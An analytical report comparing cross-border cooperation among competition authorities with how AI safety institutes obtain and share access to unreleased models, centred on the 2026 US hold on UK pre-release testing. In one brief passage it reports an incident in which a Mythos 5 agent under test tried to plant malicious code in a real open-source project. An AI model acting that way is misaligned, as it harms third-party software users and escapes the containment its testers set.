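A leniency applicant can choose between two main kinds of waiver. A procedural waiver lets authorities share information such as the applicant's identity and the likely location of the evidence, which is enough to plan a raid. A full waiver also lets them discuss the substance of the confession. Applicants often have good reason to give only a procedural waiver.

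The ICN's 2020 guidance on leniency, which OECD/ICN quote, explains why companies seeking leniency worry about their confessions being shared. A shared confession could lead to an investigation in a country where the company has not applied for leniency. Customers could use it to claim damages, and other cartel members might retaliate. Damages are a particularly serious threat in the United States, where customers can sue for three times their loss. The European Commission accepts spoken confessions partly for this reason, so that the company doesn't have to create a document that American plaintiffs could demand.

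Authorities have their own reason to respect leniency applicants' fears about evidence sharing. If they exchanged confessions freely, they might win a few more cases but receive fewer confessions. Second-generation agreements therefore often exclude leniency material, even though cartel cases are where authorities would most like to share evidence without needing consent.

Authorities can sometimes use a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets governments help each other with criminal investigations. These treaties can provide for searches and compelled testimony. But some apply only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, and many countries don't treat cartels as crimes. Requests may have to pass through a ministry and can take more than a year.

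### How often authorities cooperate

Authorities reported more cooperation in 2019 than in the first joint OECD and ICN survey in 2012. Excluding cooperation within regional networks, the share with no experience of a cross-border case fell from 31% to 9%. Cooperation had been low in 2012. The ICN (2018) concluded from that year's survey that only a relatively small number of agencies took part regularly, and the OECD concluded that few jurisdictions cooperated effectively.

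The 2019 survey probably overstates how much the average authority cooperates. Only 62 authorities responded, 58% of them European, and about half of the ICN's members did not take part. Authorities with little experience of cooperation had less reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

Cooperation also seems not to have kept up with cross-border business. *Re-engineering the Global Antitrust Network* (Carovano, 2024) cites an OECD finding that the share of international cartels investigated by more than one jurisdiction fell over about 20 years, even though authorities discovered more of these cartels. Better-equipped authorities handle most of the cases and generally act in the interests of their own economies.

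OECD/ICN asked competition authorities what limited cooperation. Of those that answered, 61% gave high importance to legal limits, 45% to the absence of waivers, 39% to other authorities' unwillingness to cooperate, 38% to a lack of time or staff, and 35% to not knowing that another authority was involved. Only 3% gave high importance to time zones. About 33 authorities rated each obstacle, so small differences between these figures mean little.

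Law and trust are hard to separate when authorities exchange evidence. An authority that is legally free to send a file may still refuse if it doesn't know whether a foreign court could order the recipient to release it. One Nordic authority told OECD/ICN that regular meetings and personal contacts had helped build trust, which was invaluable for exchanging sensitive information even though an agreement between the Nordic countries also permitted such exchanges.

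### When companies give consent

Merging companies grant confidentiality waivers because they want quick and consistent clearance. Major mergers routinely need approval in 30 or more jurisdictions, as Anderson and colleagues noted, and one late or conflicting decision can hold up the whole deal. Companies seldom consent when they expect the exchange to lead to a penalty.

In a hypothetical merger, a company loses €5 million for every month of delay. Signing a waiver would probably save it two months, worth €10 million, but would also create a 5% risk of an extra remedy costing €40 million, an expected loss of €2 million. The company signs because the expected saving is five times the expected loss.

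A cartel member has immunity in one country but faces a possible €100 million fine in another, where it has not applied for leniency. A full confidentiality waiver would raise its chance of being fined there from 20% to 60%, adding €40 million to its expected fine. The company refuses because it already has immunity in the first country.

The 2019 survey fits this explanation. The table shows the percentage of authorities that had exchanged each kind of information at least sometimes, in cases where cooperation was feasible.

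| Information exchanged | Mergers | Cartels | Abuse of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the investigation | 81% | 77% | 70% |
| Business information under a waiver | 67% | 51% | 33% |
| Confidential business information without a waiver | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Authorities were only four percentage points less likely to discuss the status of a cartel case than that of a merger, but 16 points less likely to exchange business information under a waiver. If authorities cooperated less on cartels in general, the two gaps should have been similar. The survey counts authorities, not cases, so it can't show how often companies refused waivers. But authorities named getting a waiver from the target of an investigation as one of their main difficulties.

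There are exceptions on both sides. A company that has applied for leniency everywhere it might face a fine has much less to fear from a full waiver, and may welcome coordinated requests for evidence. A merging company may hesitate if its documents would help a sceptical authority block the deal. Companies suspected of abusing a dominant position perhaps have the least reason to grant a waiver, because they have no merger to complete or immunity to gain, and it could help a second authority build a case against them.

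## How AI institutes get and share access to unreleased models

AI developers don't need clearance from the British or American institute to release a model, so these institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. A developer's willingness was not enough in September 2026, when the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from the British institute until US officials had tested them.

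### Voluntary access

The American institute works with developers under memoranda of understanding, which set out what each side intends to do. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. In May 2026 the US government added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated the first two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

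The British institute can't compel access either, but it has still had a good deal of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models.

A developer takes a risk when it gives testers access to an unreleased model. They learn what the model can do before competitors know, and they may also learn how to get round its safeguards. Lara Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that an institute that passes on too much could lose the trust of companies, which might then withhold information they are not legally required to provide. A competition authority that leaks a merger file also damages its reputation, but companies still have to notify it of future mergers.

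Confidentiality limits what an institute can tell its partners. Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased model can break into a common type of office network. Singapore's institute would like to know, because companies in Singapore use the same type of network. But the British institute could test the model only because the developer chose to give it access, and the developer may not want the nine other member institutes to learn of the finding before launch.

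### What the British and American institutes should share

Thurnherr proposed a scheme for deciding what these two institutes should pass on to the international network. She would first ask whether sharing the information would do any good, for instance by helping institutes agree on risks, trust each other or build their skills. She would then ask whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could help rivals build more capable models or make it easier for someone to cause harm. If the answer to either of these last two questions is clearly yes, she would have the institute withhold the information from the full network for now.

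| Thurnherr's group | What belongs in it | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share with the whole network by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research, detailed test methods, risk estimates and forecasts, results of tests on released models, pre-release results once the model is out | Decide case by case |
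| "High trust" | Pre-release results before the model is out, access to unreleased models, trade secrets such as model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with trusted allies |

Pre-release results appear in two groups because their sensitivity changes when the model launches. Before launch, a competitor could learn from a leak what a developer is about to sell, and a hostile government could learn which model is worth stealing. After launch, anyone can try the model, so many of the results are less secret. Detailed results could still embarrass the developer or show people how to misuse the model, so Thurnherr would continue to decide case by case.

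But results are also most useful before launch. An institute that learns of a dangerous capability a month before launch can warn its government or ask the developer for stronger safeguards before customers start using the model. Under Thurnherr's scheme, most network members would get results only after launch, although a few close allies might get them earlier.

Her categories are broad, and she suggested that later research divide them further. Finer categories would be particularly useful for pre-release results. An institute could tell partners that a model had passed a certain level of hacking skill without sharing the prompts or transcripts. Partners could still prepare their defences, and a leak would do less damage.

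Canada's institute prefers openness but would also withhold hazardous test material. This is compatible with Thurnherr's position on methods, since she worried that leaked details of how testers draw out dangerous capabilities could help criminals do the same. But a rule about hazardous content doesn't determine how to handle a harmless-looking score that a developer regards as a commercial secret.

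### American limits on new models in the summer of 2026

The US government began restricting access to new models several months before the dispute with Britain. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched days earlier. Anthropic took both offline to comply, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Officials were concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

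Later that month, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 customers, but said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

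On 26 June, the day OpenAI announced its limited release, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline for the time being.

All this happened in the same month as the presidential order that set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The order promised that the review would not become a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, but OpenAI executives said the promised framework did not exist yet. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. By August, officials were planning to review only closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's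 *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

By September, developers had good reason to take an informal request seriously, because the June directive had shown that the government could force a company to withdraw a product within days.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. According to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), the company had never bypassed the institute before, and only American vetting organisations had received the model.

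Anthropic also offered the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The British institute could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the safeguards would have interfered with some of the tests that matter most to it.

Anthropic said that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Britain's Cabinet Office said publicly only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with companies, including Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the *Financial Times* was told that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access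 to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears that American developers were becoming more "protectionist".

Yet in the same week the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity capability. A model's strong hacking skills alone therefore can't explain why Britain didn't get access to Mythos 5.1.

A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the reason was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Deccan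 Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The British tests of Astra may have been consistent with this policy if US officials had finished with it first.

The companies did not object to the request, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

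The reports disagree on some details. Kommersant presented Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a response to the White House request, but the company had withheld the model more than three weeks before Politico published its story. The request may have predated the story, or Anthropic may have guessed what the government wanted. It is also unclear how many models the British institute missed. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these three models, while other reports named only Mythos 5.1.

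Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model, while Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, privately lobbied the Americans. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration's wishes. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

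Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said he was "very confident" of this, but also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Neither Stan nor Butcher mentions any written terms between the two governments.

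Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's story to the *Telegraph*'s. It lasted almost six weeks if we count from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the previous Mythos model in June and the next one on 9 November, so an institute that loses six weeks of access can miss much of the time a model is the newest of its kind.

The British and American governments still disagree about regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use the November model, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But an institute that has to apply after launch can't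 influence the release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the British institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggested that it should also help British AI testing companies grow, and do more research on subjects such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. It could do much of this work without early access to models.

### The security argument and its weaknesses

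Anthropic had warned earlier in 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Washington had a serious reason to want to see such a model first, because officials could then repair government networks and power grids before attackers had anything similar. Each additional organisation with early access is also another place from which information could leak.

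Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the *Guardian* that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. This supports caution about sharing, but if a country can steal a model from its developer, excluding British testers removes only a small part of the risk, especially if they test it remotely without holding a copy.

American officials could also have pointed to the British institute's own security. In the July 2026 incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the episode caused no real-world harm, and the institute has since improved its monitoring and the barriers between its tests and the outside world. The official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason for the request.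 If the incident had been the real concern, the White House could have asked for proof of better security, which would have been more useful than making Britain wait for American tests to finish.

The official's reasoning applies equally to Britain. British hospitals and banks face the same attackers, and the British government has just as much interest in preparing before a model becomes widely available. The US government has more influence over the companies because they are American, but that doesn't reduce the risk to other countries.

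Waiting for the US review also leaves British testers less time. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model 40 days after finishing it, and the American review takes the full 30 days. If Britain has to wait, its testers have 10 days, or almost none if the developer decides to launch on day 31. This also hurts the United States, because British testers may find a flaw that American testers missed, and American companies and agencies will use the same model.

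Critics had already objected to how the administration made such decisions. In June Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who got access company by company, with no law, process or oversight. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable 5 offline. The British institute had the same difficulty, though neither critic was talking about it. The White House had not published its testing framework, so the institute couldn't look up how long a hold would last or how to end it.

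A short head start for American defenders seems reasonable when a model is unusually good at hacking. Delaying an ally's access to every new model, with no published deadline, is harder to justify when the ally's institute has years of experience testing models.

### Why company consent was not enough

Merger waivers work because the secrets belong to the company that signs the waiver. The White House was protecting what it saw as a national interest, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not waive.

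A reluctant home government also has less influence over a merger review than over access to an unreleased model. If the US Justice Department refuses to share its file with the European Commission, the merging companies still have to give the Commission their own documents to get clearance. The British AI institute can't delay a launch, so a developer loses little in Britain by withholding a model at the US government's request.

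Thurnherr did not anticipate this situation in her scheme. She treated the British and American institutes as similarly placed, because both countries have frontier AI companies and both institutes have information that others want. In September, however, Britain depended on the United States for access. In her terms, Washington treated pre-release access as "high trust" and did not extend that trust to Britain for 17 days.

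### A standard evaluation waiver

AI institutes could write a standard form for developers to sign, similar to the ICN's template waiver for mergers. It would let the institute that tests a model share its results with named partners, and could also let those partners test the model themselves.

| Term | What the waiver could provide |
|---|---|
| Parties | The developer, the institute that runs the test and each institute that will receive something. The developer's home government would state separately that it has no objection. |
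| Grade of result | The developer chooses whether partners receive the method, a summary of the results, full scores and transcripts, or access to the model. |
| Timing | Partners receive the material before launch, at launch or a fixed number of days later. If they have access to the model, they can start when the home country's institute starts. |
| Permitted use | Partners can use the material for research, for advice to their own governments and to protect national systems. A regulator needs separate consent to use it in a penalty case. |
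| Onward sharing | Partners can't pass the material on without written approval from the developer and the institute that sent it, and must report any leak at once. |

With the form in place, institutes would not have to negotiate from scratch for each model, which matters when they have only a few weeks to test it. They would also know what they could tell each other. At present, a cautious official may withhold a finding that the developer would have been happy to share. A developer could agree to a summary for all ten members and full transcripts for two of them, instead of having to choose between sharing everything and nothing.

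In the 40-day example, the American institute could send Britain a summary of its early results on day 15. The British government would then have 25 days to prepare, even if its own testers never received the model. Smaller institutes would probably gain the most from such summaries, because they are less likely to get early access.

The limit on permitted use would reassure developers, but it would make the waiver less useful to the EU AI Office, which is both a member of the network and a regulator. The Office might have to keep the material away from staff who handle penalty cases. Developers might otherwise leave the Office out of the waiver or agree to share only summaries with it.

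Developers could still refuse to sign a form. Because an AI developer has no clearance to speed up, it would gain mainly a good reputation and perhaps fewer duplicate tests by signing. It might sign for a model it expects to do well but refuse for one that worries it. Institutes could partly counter this by asking developers to sign once a year for all their models, so that a refusal for a particular model would stand out.

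A waiver also would not make the receiving institute more secure, so partners would still need to show that they could protect the material and contain the model during tests. This could be a condition of joining, similar to the membership levels that Adan and colleagues proposed for the network.

A waiver signed only by Anthropic would not have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1 against the White House's wishes. A statement of no objection from the US government might have helped a little. Officials could still have withdrawn it overnight, but they would have had to do so explicitly and could have been pressed to give a reason and an end date. Britain could ask for something firmer, such as a written agreement that both institutes start testing on the same day unless Washington objects to a specific model. Washington would probably insist on an exception for national security, much as the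 1991 antitrust agreement has one for each side's important interests.

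## Where competition authorities clashed on the same case

The White House's intervention over Mythos 5.1 has parallels in antitrust, where governments have objected several times to a foreign authority's treatment of their companies. In the best-known disputes, officials on both sides were already in regular contact. According to Anderson and colleagues, authorities may still disagree about a merger because their laws or market conditions differ, or because they draw different conclusions from similar facts. Governments may also have a national interest in the outcome.

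### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, 1997

In December 1996 Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas, an American maker of fighter jets and airliners. Europe's Airbus was the only other company that made large commercial jets, so the merger would leave two competitors instead of three. Airlines buy these aircraft on a single world market, and the FTC and the European Commission used much the same figures. At the end of 1996 Boeing had about 64% of outstanding orders by value, and McDonnell Douglas had about 6%, down from 19% in 1988.

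On 1 July 1997 the Federal Trade Commission decided not to oppose the merger. Its staff had interviewed more than forty airlines, and the majority concluded that McDonnell Douglas no longer had any real influence on competition for commercial aircraft. Mary Azcuenaga, the only commissioner who disagreed, pointed out that the company had still won about 4% of orders in 1996. She would have investigated further.

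The European Commission asked whether the merger would strengthen a company that was already dominant, and its officials thought it would, partly because of McDonnell Douglas's military work. They calculated that Boeing would roughly double its revenue from military aircraft research, mostly funded by the US government, and expected some of that know-how to carry over to airliners. Boeing denied that its recent commercial aircraft had benefited from such research.

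Both agencies were uneasy about contracts that made Boeing the exclusive supplier to American, Delta and Continental for 20 years. The FTC majority called them "potentially troubling" but chose only to monitor them. The Commission made Boeing give up its exclusive rights and agree not to sign similar contracts for ten years. Boeing also agreed to license patents from publicly funded research to competitors and to keep McDonnell Douglas's airliner business in a separate company for ten years. The Commission cleared the merger on those terms on 30 July.

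The political dispute was much fiercer than the legal one. The US House of Representatives voted 416 to 2 to warn the Europeans against interfering. The Independent reported that the settlement had averted a transatlantic trade war. President Clinton welcomed the settlement in the White House's *Statement by the President on EU Approval of Boeing-McDonnell Douglas Merger* (1997), saying the merger would help consolidate the defence industry and save 14,000 jobs.

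The FTC majority denied that it had cleared the deal to create a national champion, and said that Congress had given it no power to approve harmful mergers for the sake of trade. In Europe, the French and Spanish governments owned parts of Airbus. Each agency's conclusion suited its own side's manufacturer, so it is hard to tell how much national interest mattered. But the different legal tests could have produced the same split without it, because a small competitor in decline may matter little to future competition and still strengthen a dominant firm that acquires it.

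### General Electric and Honeywell, 2001

American and European officials jointly interviewed several witnesses in the General Electric case. Deborah Majoras, then deputy head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, also went to Brussels a month before the decision to meet Mario Monti, the EU competition commissioner. In *GE-Honeywell* (2001), a speech about the case, she described a disagreement over what the facts meant.

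The Commission considered General Electric dominant in engines for large airliners because it had 65% of outstanding orders for aircraft still in production. American officials pointed out that much of this came from one exclusive contract, for the Boeing 737. Without the 737, General Electric had 44%, Rolls-Royce 27% and Pratt & Whitney 23%. The Americans also gave more weight to customers, who described fierce competition and deep discounts.

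The two sides also disagreed about how discounted bundles of engines and avionics would affect General Electric's competitors. The Commission expected the competitors to become unable to cover their costs, while American officials expected them to respond by working together or cutting their own prices. The American officials were unwilling to give up an immediate discount to avoid a monopoly that might never happen.

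Patterson and Shapiro (2002), in *Transatlantic Divergence in GE/Honeywell*, blamed the divergence on European doctrine and the lack of quick, independent court review. They had worked for General Electric on the case, as its lead American lawyer and its economic expert. Neven (2005), in a more detached account, *The attempted merger between General Electric and Honeywell*, also criticised the Commission's evidence. Neven suspected that officials had strayed from their mandate because they expected only light scrutiny in court, but described some of the evidence for this as casual. McGuire and Morgan concluded that the Commission had analysed the deal poorly, and that a lack of communication with the Americans was not the cause.

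In December 2005 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the Commission's prohibition of the General Electric/Honeywell merger, but not the bundling theory that had caused the dispute. Goodman (2006), in *Court of First Instance Upholds Prohibition of General Electric/Honeywell*, explains that the judges agreed General Electric was already dominant in large engines but found that the Commission had not shown that General Electric would have an incentive to bundle them with avionics. They upheld the ban because the companies' products overlapped in engines for large regional jets, engines for corporate jets and small marine gas turbines.

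It is hard to blame the clash on the wording of the EU's dominance test alone, because judges applying that test found the evidence on bundling too weak. But they also accepted that the overlaps, to which the Justice Department had not objected, justified a prohibition. A more careful Commission might therefore have prohibited the deal anyway, with a less controversial explanation.

There is less evidence that Europe was protecting its own companies. An American senator accused the Commission of doing so, and Monti and a colleague rejected the charge, according to Agence Europe's *Through Monti and de Palacio, Commission responds strongly to criticisms* (2001). Honeywell's American competitors, such as United Technologies and Rockwell Collins, also stood to gain from the prohibition. The authorities of 11 jurisdictions besides the United States cleared the deal.

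### The Microsoft and Google conduct cases

In July 1994 the Justice Department and the European Commission worked together to settle complaints about Microsoft's contracts with computer makers on similar terms, after Microsoft agreed to let them share its information. Their later cases against Microsoft concerned different conduct. The Justice Department sued in 1998, mainly over Microsoft's efforts to stop the Netscape web browser from becoming a threat to Windows. An appeals court upheld the central finding of illegal monopoly in 2001 but overturned an order to split the company, and the Department settled that November.

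In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million. It found that Microsoft had illegally tied its media player to Windows and withheld information that other companies needed to make their server software work well with Windows. It ordered Microsoft to share the information and offer a version of Windows without the player. Hewitt Pate, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, criticised the decision the same day. When the EU court upheld it in 2007, his successor, Thomas Barnett, warned that the judgment could discourage innovation. Neelie Kroes, the EU competition commissioner, replied that it was unacceptable for an American official to criticise a European court.

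Differences in law played a larger part here than in the two mergers. Under EU law, a dominant company has a special responsibility not to weaken the competition that remains. American courts are more reluctant to make a successful company help its competitors. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged in a report on single-firm conduct that authorities had converged less in this area than on cartels and mergers. The department withdrew the report in 2009 because its new leaders thought the report was too lenient towards dominant firms, so the official American position had changed within a few years.

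The Google cases also show how American enforcement changed. In January 2013 the FTC closed an investigation into whether Google unfairly favoured its own services in search results, after concluding that Google's changes to its results page could plausibly be seen as improvements for users. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its shopping comparison service a better position than competing services. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Google handled a larger share of searches in most European countries than in the United States, so the two agencies were dealing with different markets as well as different laws.

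In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, later reduced to about €4.1 billion, partly for making phone manufacturers install its search app. The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020 over its payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and won in August 2024. By then the two authorities had similar concerns. American politicians and enforcers had become more suspicious of large technology companies, which probably did more to bring the authorities' views closer than meetings with European officials did.

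### Microsoft and Activision Blizzard, 2023

In January 2022 Microsoft announced that it would buy the American games company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. Cloud gaming services let people play over the internet without a powerful console or computer. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission both feared that Microsoft would keep popular games such as *Call of Duty* off competing cloud gaming services, but they disagreed about the remedy.

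Microsoft offered to license the games to competing services for ten years. The CMA rejected a version of this offer and prohibited the merger on 26 April 2023. It didn't want to supervise the licences for a decade, and thought they might not suit new kinds of services in a young market. The Commission accepted licences for Europe on 15 May, reasoning that they would bring the games to more services than before. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, publicly criticised that solution the same day.

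In the United States, the FTC had also objected to the deal, but in July a federal judge refused to stop it while the agency pursued its case. Microsoft then proposed a different deal to the CMA, under which the French games company Ubisoft would get Activision's cloud streaming rights outside the European Economic Area for 15 years. The CMA cleared this version on 13 October, and the companies completed the merger that day.

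British and EU merger law had similar tests, and the agencies examined the same product and much the same evidence. Neither agency had a national company at the centre of the case. They disagreed mostly about whether a regulator could rely on Microsoft's promises. Closer contact might have helped them understand each other on that question without leading them to agree.

| Case | Decisions | Main source of disagreement | National interest |
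|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing/McDonnell Douglas | US cleared it; EU cleared it on conditions | Legal test and the importance of a declining competitor | Strong on both sides |
| General Electric/Honeywell | US cleared it on conditions; EU prohibited it | Predictions from broadly similar facts, with some difference in law | Alleged, but with weak evidence |
| Microsoft | US settled; EU fined it and ordered changes | Law on dominant firms and partly different conduct | Limited |
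| Google search results | US closed its investigation; EU fined Google | Law, evidence and Google's position in each market | Stronger in later disputes |
| Microsoft/Activision Blizzard | UK prohibited the first version; EU cleared it on conditions; US agency lost in court | Confidence in promised remedies | Little sign of it |

### Why comity rarely settled these disputes

Negative comity means that an authority considers another country's important interests before it acts, and may narrow its case or hold back. Under positive comity, it can ask another country's authority to deal with anticompetitive conduct in its own territory. The 1991 agreement between the US and the European Commission includes both.

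The EU and the US used negative comity in the Boeing case. According to *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997 declaring a concentration compatible* (1997), the European Commission asked the FTC on 26 June to consider Europe's interest in competition between aircraft makers. Robert Pitofsky, the FTC's chairman, promised the same day to do so, and five days later the FTC decided not to oppose the merger. On 13 July the US government told the Commission that a prohibition could harm US defence interests and that a forced sale of the airliner business would probably fail and cost jobs.

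The Commission limited its action to civil aircraft and did not ask Boeing to sell the airliner business. American concerns may have influenced this, although the Commission said it had not established that the merger would create or strengthen a dominant position in defence. The request to the FTC had no visible effect. An agency can consider a foreign government's concerns, but it still has to apply its own legislature's laws.

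Positive comity is more useful when the other authority is better placed to investigate. The one well-known formal request began in April 1997, when the Justice Department asked the Commission to examine airline booking systems, which travel agents used to compare fares and sell tickets. Sabre, owned by American Airlines' parent company, suspected European airlines of withholding information and booking functions from it to help Amadeus, a competing system part-owned by Air France, Lufthansa and Iberia.

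The Commission sent formal objections to Air France in March 1999. In July 2000 it closed the case after Air France agreed to offer Sabre terms equivalent to those it gave Amadeus. The request succeeded, but it took more than three years, during which Sabre was losing business. Companies can also complain directly to a foreign authority, which gives their own government less reason to make a formal request.

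A second agreement between the US and the EU in 1998 expanded positive comity, in which one authority asks another to act, but it did not cover mergers. Even if it had, it would hardly have helped with the General Electric or Boeing deals. Such a request makes sense when the other authority agrees that there may be a problem, but the US and EU authorities had already examined these deals and disagreed about them.

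### American pressure on foreign enforcement since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs and other measures against governments that imposed unfair fines, taxes or regulations on American companies. In April the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets fixed duties for the largest online platforms. The White House called the fines economic extortion. In August Trump threatened further tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology.

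The dispute over online advertising was particularly odd because American antitrust officials had already won a similar case. In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the technology that websites use to sell advertising. On 5 September the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own services in that business. Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation to cancel out the fine. The press reported that the EU's trade commissioner had delayed the fine by several days because of tariff negotiations.

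When American officials complained about the Boeing and Honeywell cases, they mostly disputed the Commission's reasoning. In 2025 the American government tied antitrust and digital regulation directly to tariffs. The Commission still imposed the advertising fine, but the tariff threats may have had more effect elsewhere. South Korea had been debating new platform laws, and in a joint document of November 2025, while it was negotiating tariffs, it promised that its rules for online platforms would not discriminate against American companies.

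Competition officials can do little about tariff threats. Comity allows one government to explain its interests to another, which remains free to proceed. A tariff threat makes proceeding expensive for exporters unconnected to the case, such as carmakers, and brings in ministers who must weigh those exporters' losses against a penalty for Google.

### How rare the clashes are

Officials who work on international cases often object that a few famous disputes give the wrong impression. Randolph Tritell, who was responsible for international antitrust at the FTC, wrote in *International Antitrust Convergence* (2005) that the American and European authorities were reviewing dozens of cases in parallel each year, mostly mergers. He said that with only rare exceptions the two sides analysed the issues in the same or a similar way, and that they negotiated compatible remedies in nearly all mergers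 that worried both of them.

His article gives no precise count. If the authorities reviewed 30 mergers together each year, they would have reviewed 300 over the decade to 2005. Two serious clashes, over Boeing and General Electric, would be less than 1% of them. The rate would still be low even if a few less famous cases were missing from the list.

The clashes matter more by value than by number, because they tend to involve very large deals. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2014 OECD estimate that divergent decisions had affected about $100 billion of cross-border mergers since 1995. The General Electric deal alone was worth more than $40 billion. The OECD estimate long predates Microsoft's purchase of Activision.

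Authorities can reach compatible decisions even on a very large merger. When the German company Bayer bought the American seed company Monsanto in 2018, the companies filed in more than 30 jurisdictions. The Commission and the Justice Department worked with authorities in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and South Africa. The American settlement alone required Bayer to sell about $9 billion of assets. All the authorities recognised that the companies' direct overlap in seeds and pesticides was a problem. Remedies are easier to coordinate in such a case than when authorities disagree about whether there is any harm.

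Charles Stark, who had run foreign commerce at the Justice Department's antitrust division for more than 20 years, was less optimistic in a reply printed alongside Tritell's article. He agreed that the two systems had converged a great deal, but called the record on individual outcomes mixed. For instance, American and European courts had applied opposite principles to British Airways' loyalty payments to travel agents. A count of mergers leaves out conduct cases like this one, although the laws differ most on conduct.

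The count also leaves out mergers that companies abandon before the authorities reach formal decisions. In 2018 the American chipmaker Qualcomm gave up a $44 billion purchase of its Dutch competitor NXP. Eight other authorities had cleared the deal, but China, then in a trade dispute with the United States, had not approved it by the deadline. Because China never prohibited the deal, a list of contradictory decisions might not include it. Companies may also avoid proposing a merger if their lawyers expect trouble in one major jurisdiction.

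Some conflicts are only partial. In 2011 the American and European authorities approved Seagate's purchase of Samsung's hard disk business without conditions, while China required Seagate to keep the business separate for a time. The merger went ahead, but the companies had to wait for some of the savings they expected from combining operations. Whether this counts as a clash depends on the definition, and a very low conflict rate may result from leaving such cases out.

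### When the strictest authority decides for everyone

Because one major authority's refusal can stop a merger everywhere, the risk of a mistaken refusal grows with the number of authorities that review it. Suppose five authorities review a harmless merger, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly prohibiting it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one prohibits it is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

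Real authorities look at similar evidence and talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent and the true figure would be lower. But the calculation shows how a system can block many good mergers even if each authority is right most of the time. The same arrangement also protects people from careless authorities, because if four overlook a harmful merger, the fifth can still stop it.

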